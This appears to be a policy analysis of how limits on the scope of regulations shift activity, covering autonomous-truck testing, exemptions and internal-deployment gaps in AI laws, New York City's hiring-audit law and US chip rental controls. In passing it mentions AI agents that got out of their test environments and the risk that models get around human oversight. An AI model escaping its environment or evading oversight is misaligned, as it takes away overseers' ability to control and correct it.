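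Some of this testing would have gone to Texas anyway. The road between Dallas and Houston is one of the busiest freight routes in the country, the weather is mild in winter, and Texas passed a law in 2017 that stopped its cities from making their own rules for autonomous vehicles. Aurora might have started there even if California had been open. The share of Texan truck testing that the ban caused is therefore uncertain, but the example of the Californian companies suggests that it was well above zero.

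The DMV finalised its new rules on 28 April 2026, according to a state legislator at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, and issued the first heavy-truck permits in August. Companies therefore wanted to come back, or at least to have the option. But a permit doesn't show that a company has driven any miles, and four months is too short to expect much driving. The draft rules of 2025 required heavy vehicles to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next. Five trucks driving 100,000 miles a year each would need a year to complete one stage.

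Even if truck testing in California grows quickly, the growth may not come from testing that had left the state. Companies now have depots, customers and trained staff in Texas that would be expensive to move, so the switching costs that once discouraged them from leaving California now discourage them from leaving Texas. They are more likely to extend their routes west to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which their trucks couldn't reach without a human driver during the ban. If testing were returning, growth in truck miles would slow in Texas as miles rose in California. If Texan growth continued at its old pace, the Californian miles would be new activity.

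The ban shifted the risks of testing from Californians to Texans and Arizonans, so whether it reduced harm overall depends on how the trucks would have performed on California's roads. It also deprived California's regulators of several years of experience. The DMV was writing detailed rules for driverless trucks in 2025, when such trucks were already making regular deliveries in Texas.

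## What AI laws leave out

California's ban on heavy autonomous trucks covered testing as well as commercial use. The main duties in AI laws, by contrast, usually start only when a model or service reaches people outside the company that built it. Some laws also relax these duties for models that anyone can download or that exist only for research.

### Five laws compared

| Law | In force | Open-weight models | Internal deployment | Research |
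|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2024, in stages; general-purpose model duties since August 2025 | Released from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Disputed | Exempt if science is the sole purpose; most work before release is also exempt |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No exemption | Covered for large developers | No general exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No exemption | Covered for large developers | Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt |
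| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | No exemption | Covered for large developers | No general exemption, but sharing a model mainly for research isn't "deploying" it |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Since August 2023 | No exemption by name; duties apply to public services | Exempt | Exempt if there is no service to the public |

The three American laws are similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the other two. All three apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put most duties on "large frontier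 developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

None of the three exempts open-weight models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer deploys a model when it lets an outsider use, copy or modify the model, or combine it with other software. This closely describes publishing the weights, so a developer that posts a frontier model online has to publish a transparency report about it, just as it would when selling access.

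The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft of 19 May, excluded a model's original trainer from the definition of "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created a modified version. The drafters probably meant that the original developer would not be responsible for the modified version. But outsiders soon modify any popular open-weight model, so the clause, read literally, could have exempted the model's developer from the law altogether. Another amendment, filed two days later, deleted the clause. The enacted law doesn't specify who is responsible for a modified version.

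New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and also Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The exemption probably affects almost no one yet, because only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois has no university exemption, but it lets developers share an unreleased model without publishing a transparency report if the sharing is mainly for research, development or evaluation. This makes it easier to bring in outside testers before release.

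China's measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An April 2023 draft also covered research and development, but regulators removed this after public comment. A stated aim of the final text is to balance development with security. China's exclusion is the clearest of the five on internal use because it lists the types of organisation it leaves out.

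### The EU's exemptions

Four provisions of the EU AI Act exempt research or open-source work from some or all of its duties. The drafters gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose but aren't legally binding.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The main limit on the exemption is the word "sole". A model that a university trains only to study how networks learn is exempt, but a commercial chatbot stays covered when a scientist uses it, because it was not built only for science. Without that limit, a company could exempt any product by selling it to laboratories.

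Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 extends this to work on commercial products, so a company can experiment with a future product without meeting the duties that apply once the product is on the market or in service.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore try out a hiring tool on invented applicants without the Act applying, but not on real ones. This limit may matter in the European Commission's 2026 inquiries into AI agents that got out of their test environments.

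Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exclusion "surprisingly limited", because it doesn't apply to systems that the Act prohibits, classes as high-risk, or requires to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems have few or no duties under the Act anyway, so a developer gains little by choosing an open licence.

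Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from writing the technical documentation that other developers prepare for regulators and the information pack for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model above a compute threshold.

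Recital 102, as Orrick quotes it, says that open-source software can contribute to research and innovation and help the European economy grow. Recital 104 justifies the split in Article 53(2) more specifically, on the grounds that publishing a model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain, but not necessarily what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright.

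An open-weight model doesn't count as open-source under the Act if its licence forbids commercial use, according to guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether these exemptions are too narrow or too wide. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act covers far more research than AI researchers realise, and that its exceptions often don't fit how they work. While the EU was negotiating the Act, EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AI Act* asked for a "practical" research exception and a clear statement that sharing open-source components in public repositories would not trigger duties. Other scholars worry that companies will present commercial work as research. Both complaints can be right, because a vague exemption may discourage a cautious university while a company with a large legal department makes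 full use of it.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act is unclear about whether it applies to a model that a company uses internally before releasing it. For example, an American company might give a new model to its own engineers, some of them in Dublin, months before customers can use it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4, which its staff had for six months before the public release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). Whether the Act applies during those months depends on how lawyers read its general terms.

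Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use. The most direct relies on the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the supplier's "own use" in the Union. The Act also applies to deployers located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes, so the Dublin office could be one. If only the engineers in California used the model but sent the results to Dublin, the Act might still apply, because it covers foreign companies whose AI output people use in the Union.

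Pistillo's other reading is that internal use counts as "placing on the market". The Act defines this as making a system available in the Union for the first time, for use or distribution, as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company that gives a tool to its own staff is arguably doing that. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

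These readings work better for systems than for models. For general-purpose models, the Act's scope provision mentions only placing on the market, and its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. Pistillo replies that engineers use the model as part of a system, with access to code and computers. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

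But the best argument against coverage is also in Recital 97, and Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. Under the recital, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. So the dispute over models may depend on what "essential" means. A model that summarises staff meetings is clearly not essential to the company's products. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model looks essential, though the company could reply that its engineers would otherwise have written the code.

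Even if the Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) might exempt a model that a company uses only for AI research. To decide what counts as scientific research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product research. This suggests two tests, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, as researchers sometimes do, would pass both tests. A project to train commercial models on fewer chips would fail the test of purpose.

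Pistillo acknowledges that neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and applied and privately funded research counts as scientific under the EU's data protection law. Purpose can also change, as when researchers publish a new learning method and their employer later builds a product on it. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve designs algorithms, which sounds like science, but it has also improved Google's data centres, chip design and the training of the models it runs on. Under Pistillo's reading, this work is product research and the exemption would not apply.

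Pistillo's chapter says that coverage "remains an open question", but its summary calls the provisions on scope a "clear-cut rule". Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version, makes the more modest claim that "a case can be made" for coverage. The text supports little more than that, at least for general-purpose models. The case is stronger for systems, because the Act itself contains the words "own use".

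The dispute over whether the Act covers internal use matters most for models that a company never releases. The developer of a covered model with systemic risk has to manage that risk throughout the model's life, including during development before release. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for tests of a model's ability to automate AI research. If the Act doesn't cover internal use, the developer of a model that never reaches the market has no duty under the Act to run those tests.

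### Internal use in American law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU Act with the California and New York laws and a US Senate bill. It also concludes that the EU Act probably covers most internal use, but it relies on the earlier version of Pistillo's work for this, so it adds little independent support. The comparison is more useful for the American texts.

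California and New York define deployment as giving a third party access, so a company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report for it. In both states, though, a large developer has to publish a safety framework covering how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It also has to send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. Incident reports must include whether the incident involved internal use.

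The framework also has to explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how far they rely on the results. Presumably a week's trial by three engineers would not count as extensive use, but having the model do half the company's programming would. Between those cases the developer decides for itself, as Tesla does when it classes its software as Level 2.

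The law uses the undefined word "extensively" only in the provision about reviewing safeguards, so the missing definition matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe "extensive" use as the threshold that triggers the duties, but the quarterly summaries and the general duty to manage internal risk don't depend on it. A developer that read the word very narrowly could delay a review but would still have to report its assessments.

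Their point about timing is harder to answer. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the developer decides which changes are big enough to report and could treat each one as minor. The next quarterly report contains a summary, and neither state requires the underlying test results. Outsiders have more chances to notice such changes in a released product, because customers and researchers can test each new version.

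Regulators also need to know which companies to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights from developers, but it bans only non-compliant deployment, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that nothing would enforce the duty against a company that never released its model.

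New York's law also has a geographic gap, because it applies only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to local users, wherever the company is based. But a purely internal model has no outside users, so a developer that built and used it entirely in another state could stay outside New York's law until release.

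Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and it addresses part of their complaint about verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including those on internal use. But the Illinois law also leaves "extensively" undefined.

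The Illinois law's start dates leave another gap. From January 2027, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but it does not have to publish a framework for making such assessments until a year later. Under the Illinois law alone, a developer that had made no assessment could send nothing during that year. Few if any could take advantage of this, because California already requires the largest developers to have a framework.

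### Three kinds of avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how a company might escape duties under the EU AI Act without breaking it. The paper uses the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and it includes only strategies that fit this definition and would benefit the company. Companies have reason to look for such strategies, since the paper cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or up to 17 percent of development costs, and the largest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

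They sort the strategies by how much of the law a company escapes.

| Strategy | Possible AI example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law's scope | Pass AI results through ordinary software abroad before they reach Europe | Seeds altered by radiation instead of genetic engineering |
| Use an exemption | Release a model as open-source in a form that few others can use | Japan's "research" whaling |
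| Choose a lighter category | Sell a product for schools as a general-purpose model | A 2001 Chrysler classed as a light truck |

A company could try to stay outside the Act's scope by running an AI system abroad that labels videos by their pictures, speech and sound. A simple program, also abroad, would merge the labels into one tag, and only the tag would reach European users of a video search. The company could then argue that nobody in Europe uses the AI's output. The argument may fail, because the rule on foreign systems is meant to prevent circumvention (Recital 22).

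Yew and colleagues compare this to seed producers who, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that did not legally count as modified. Breeders had already used radiation for decades before those rules existed, so some of the later production would have happened anyway, which weakens the precedent.

A company could qualify for an exemption by publishing a model under an open licence without the documentation, or by choosing a design so expensive to run that hardly anyone else could use it. It would escape some duties and give the public little in return. Japan set a precedent when it killed about 330 whales a year under the exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. This was relabelling, since the hunting carried on under a different description.

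Yew and colleagues also cite less successful attempts to use an exemption, from American patent law. Courts allow some experimental use of other people's inventions, but several defendants who claimed this protection for work that brought in revenue lost their cases. Judges can narrow an exemption that seems broad as written by considering the purpose of the activity.

A company could get into a lighter category by presenting an AI product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in classrooms. The Act lists education among its high-risk areas, and high-risk systems have heavier duties than general-purpose models. A company could also train a model with slightly less computing power than the systemic-risk threshold. Yew and colleagues compare this to a small 2001 vehicle that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck, avoiding the stricter environmental rules for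 passenger cars. This is redesign, as with the heavier Japanese cars that Ito and Sallee studied.

Most of these AI strategies are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues say that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote, because companies were still working out how to respond, and that courts might rule out some of the strategies. Their precedents show that people have exploited similar gaps, but most of these cases were noticed because someone exploited the gap. A fair estimate of how often this happens would also need to include the exemptions that nobody abused, which are rarely written about.

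Yew and colleagues also judge conduct against the law's purpose, so they don't count every use of an exemption as avoidance. A company that publishes a well-documented model and uses Article 53(2) to skip the paperwork is doing what the drafters hoped for. This is intended sorting, even if the company released the model because of the exemption.

### From an opening to its use

Reading a law shows which channels are open and roughly how much lighter the duties are in each. This helps to estimate b in the moving condition, which is the compliance burden a firm escapes. It is much less help in estimating the switching cost s and the lost value v, which depend on the firm's business.

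For the EU's open-source exemption, v is probably large. A developer that sells access to its model would have to give away the weights to avoid some documentation, and it would not avoid even that if the model had systemic risk. The exemption, in Article 53(2), might persuade a company that was already close to publishing its model, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for many releases. A commercial company would lose even more by using the scientific exemption, because it could not sell anything the exemption covers.

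A company that keeps a model internal for longer only delays its sales, and it can use the model in the meantime. The American state laws add a small reason to wait, since release requires a public report while internal use requires a framework and confidential summaries. They require the same public report whether the company publishes the weights or sells access. So if they move activity at all, it should be towards longer internal use, not open weights.

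The texts can't show whether companies respond this way. Before any of the five laws was in force, OpenAI kept GPT-4 inside the company for six months, so a similar delay today would not be evidence of avoidance. Better evidence would be if these internal periods changed in length once a law took effect, and changed more among the developers it covered than among those it did not.

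## Studies of firms that decide whether a law covers them

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers to check what employers do when they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of this "bias audit" on its website and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool.

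The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though it doesn't prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can still comply, but that ratio might help someone sue under another law.

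### How the rule defined "substantially"

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the final rule from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, a tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021). The agency's original proposal would have required audits of most such tools, according to NYSSCPA (2024), New York's society of accountants.

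The weight test is easy to get around. If an employer bases 40 percent of its decision on a software score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on references, the software is covered. Changing the weights to a third each means the software is no longer covered, although its influence has barely fallen.

The test also produces odd results. It excludes software that counts for half the decision if an interview counts for the other half, but covers software that counts for 11 percent if nine other criteria count for slightly under 10 percent each.

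An employer can escape the law with almost no effort by keeping the same software and changing a setting. The burdens it escapes include the price of an audit and the legal risk of publishing the results. But software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications should still be covered, because the employer relies on it alone at that stage. One example from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is a tool that screens résumés early in the process.

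Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises that companies can properly consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. So an employer that sets its weights to give managers that role may be obeying the law.

### Searching employers' websites

The DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so researchers have to look for them one employer at a time. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

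This was an early result, from about four months after the law took effect. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers added employers they already knew had published audits, so 5 percent is probably higher than the rate among New York employers generally. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers learned of two more audit reports by emailing employers.

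Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for over a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report estimated that more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software. Most of that gap can't be counted as lawbreaking, because some tracking software only stores applications and some of those companies may not use its scores for jobs in New York.

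### Three explanations for a missing audit

An employer with no published audit may not use a tool the law covers, may have judged its tool to be outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it covers them.

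Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. This is limited evidence, because that answer could come from a company with no hiring software or from one that had judged its software exempt, and a company that was ignoring the law would have had little reason to reply.

Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. This is migration, since the screening moved from software that must be audited to recruiters, who don't have to be. Applicants gained only if the recruiters are less biased than the software, and nobody has to publish an impact ratio for recruiters.

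Other evidence suggests that some employers know the law covers them and don't comply. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

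Some employers may also misunderstand when the law applies. Several posted notices saying they didn't rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't apply to its tool.

Software vendors' customer lists would help to separate these explanations by identifying which employers have a scoring tool. Those employers' settings and hiring records would then show how much the score counts and how often recruiters depart from it. The dates of any changes would also help, since an employer that cut the software's weight from 40 to 33 percent in June 2023 probably did so because of the law. If an employer had used equal weights for years, the law never covered it, so it did not move any activity out of the law's reach.

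A study could also compare how the same companies hire in New York and in other cities before and after July 2023, as Buchak and colleagues did with counties and mortgages. If companies cut the weight of software scores only in New York, the law would be the likely cause.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That is about one for every two companies, but it isn't an estimate for the whole city, because the agency picked the sample and the violations were only potential.

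Hoodline (2026) reports that the DCWP relied on complaints and received only two in the period. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. An applicant who gets no notice may also never learn that software was involved, so employers that break the notice rule are the least likely to draw complaints.

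The DCWP also made little use of the city's technology office to decide whether a tool fell under the law, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers' judgements about coverage therefore went largely unchecked. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, but an employer that doesn't expect an inspection has little reason to worry about it.

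Enforcement may now get stricter. The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps could show how an employer uses a score, which can't be seen on a website. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained staff, money and a research division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions.

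A 2026 city law requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal. Neither changes the weight test, so better enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law but not those that set their weights to stay outside it.

### When a person has the last word

Lawmakers often exempt software that only advises a person, just as California exempts Level 2 cars from its permit rules, because a human is supposed to be in control. The danger is that the person approves the software's advice without checking it. A recruiter who has an hour to approve software's verdicts on 500 applications has about seven seconds for each, so although the recruiter officially decides, the result is almost the same as if the software did.

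Yew and colleagues suggest that companies could escape the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, by adding a human to the process as a "human veneer". They point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so adding a human may not reduce the risk. The strategy would probably fail for the most sensitive uses. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a human's presence alone can hardly exempt them.

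US medical law defines an exemption more carefully. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to doctors doesn't count as a medical device. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the suggestion can qualify, but one that analyses a scan can't, even if a doctor checks the result carefully.

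In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration loosened its interpretation of the exemption. The agency had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers no longer have to add poor options just to make a list, but doctors may find it easier to accept a single answer without checking it.

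The medical exemption depends mainly on the product, whereas New York's test depends on each employer's practices. An inspector can check whether the software explains its recommendations. The exemption also benefits the public, because a developer that wants it has to show doctors the reasoning behind those recommendations. But it requires only that doctors can review the reasoning, and a busy doctor may not do so.

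### How much influence is enough

Workday, which sells hiring software to large employers, has supported limiting AI rules to tools that are a "controlling" factor in a decision. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because a low one could cover software that plays a trivial part in hiring and spread enforcement thin. But Workday also has a commercial interest in a high threshold, because its customers can keep a recruiter in charge and argue that the software is not a controlling factor.

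Connecticut and Illinois have chosen broader tests. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring, and they may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The table shows how each test applies to two invented employers.

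| Test | Software score counts equally with an interview | Software score counts for 11%, the most of ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| New York City: more weight than any other criterion | Outside | Covered |
| Workday's preference: "controlling" factor | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Connecticut: "substantial factor" | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Illinois: use of AI for covered purposes | Covered | Covered |

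Connecticut's broader test comes with lighter duties. Employers there will have to give notice and explain what the tool does, but they won't need an audit. This lowers the compliance burden, so fewer employers should rearrange their hiring to avoid the law. Without an audit, applicants lose the impact ratios, although courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias.

### The EU's high-risk filter

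The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Article 6(3) lets a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, conclude that a listed system doesn't materially influence decisions and so isn't high-risk. The system must do a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. Software that checks whether an application is complete could qualify, but software that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

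The provider makes this judgement once for all its customers, so regulators have fewer decisions to check than in New York, where each employer decides for itself. But the provider can't control what customers do with the product, and an employer might reject people based on a summary that the provider meant only as preparation. Yew and colleagues cite several scholars who criticise the filter because providers assess themselves.

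Providers that use the filter must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it in a May 2026 deal. The deal also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The register would name the providers that had judged themselves outside the high-risk rules, a list that researchers in New York lack. But a provider might be missing from the register either because it has no such system or because it is ignoring the law.

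The best evidence so far is what companies expected from earlier drafts of the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the German initiative appliedAI and its partners, 33 percent thought their systems would be high-risk, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent. In 2023 appliedAI reviewed 106 business AI systems and put 18 percent in the high-risk category and 42 percent in lower ones, but could not classify the other 40 percent. A provider choosing its own category under the Act will benefit from picking a lower one, an incentive the start-ups did not have when they answered the survey.

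## Data on open models, training compute and rented chips

Rented chips provide the clearest evidence so far that a limit on an AI rule's scope has moved activity. Chips are easier to track than New York employers' use of hiring software, which leaves little public trace, because they have owners and rental prices. Until November 2026, a US exporter needed a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company, but a data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chip to that company, and Chinese developers rented many of them. The evidence on training-compute thresholds is much weaker. Researchers have described several ways around the thresholds, but nobody has shown that a developer used one to avoid a law. The evidence that exemptions lead companies to release open-weight models is weaker still, and some developers have moved away from European users instead.

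### Renting what a company may not buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. A Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy Nvidia's best chips unless the exporter had a licence. But a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the same developer over the internet. For training a model, renting chips is much the same as buying them, because the developer can download the finished weights wherever the chips are.

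*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the estimate that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad in 2026. Two thirds of this rental demand falls on Southeast Asia, which would be about 15 percent of China's total. No public data show who rents what there. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63 percent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

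Some of this renting would have happened without the export rules. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has users all over the world and would want some computers near them. If Chinese companies would have rented 5 percent of their computing power abroad anyway, the rules account for 18 percentage points of the renting, but only 8 if they would have rented 15 percent.

The lower baseline seems more likely for companies that train large models. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips perform about 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so a developer that can't import Nvidia chips has a good reason to rent them abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs,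 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The expected delay suggests that Moonshot uses this computing to develop models, and not only to be near foreign customers.

Smuggling was another way around the restrictions. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. Smuggling isn't migration, because it breaks the rule instead of using a gap in it, but it gives buyers another way to get computing power when they can no longer rent it.

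It is unclear whether the move to rented chips made the United States less safe. The American government can cut off access to a chip in Malaysia more easily than to one in Shenzhen, and it has now given Malaysian data centres 90 days to get a licence. The earlier restriction therefore gave the United States some control over future training, but the government can't take back models that Chinese companies have already trained in Malaysia.

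### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule also covers renting, which BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Britain responded to the fringe banks in a similar way in the 1970s.

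"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would be 2.7 times the limit. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and it has the same score. Running continuously at 40 percent of peak speed, a realistic rate, 760 H100s would need about a year to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A serious developer therefore gains little by staying just under the chip limit.

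A developer might instead rent chips at several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. Renting 700 chips at each of five unlinked sites would work poorly for training one model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

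The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat. The same chips can do exempt or restricted work, so a data centre would have to know what its customer is running. The rule also covers customers who later switch to a restricted use, but someone has to notice the switch. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is American and the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American cloud companies in those countries still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, because the rental rule applies everywhere.

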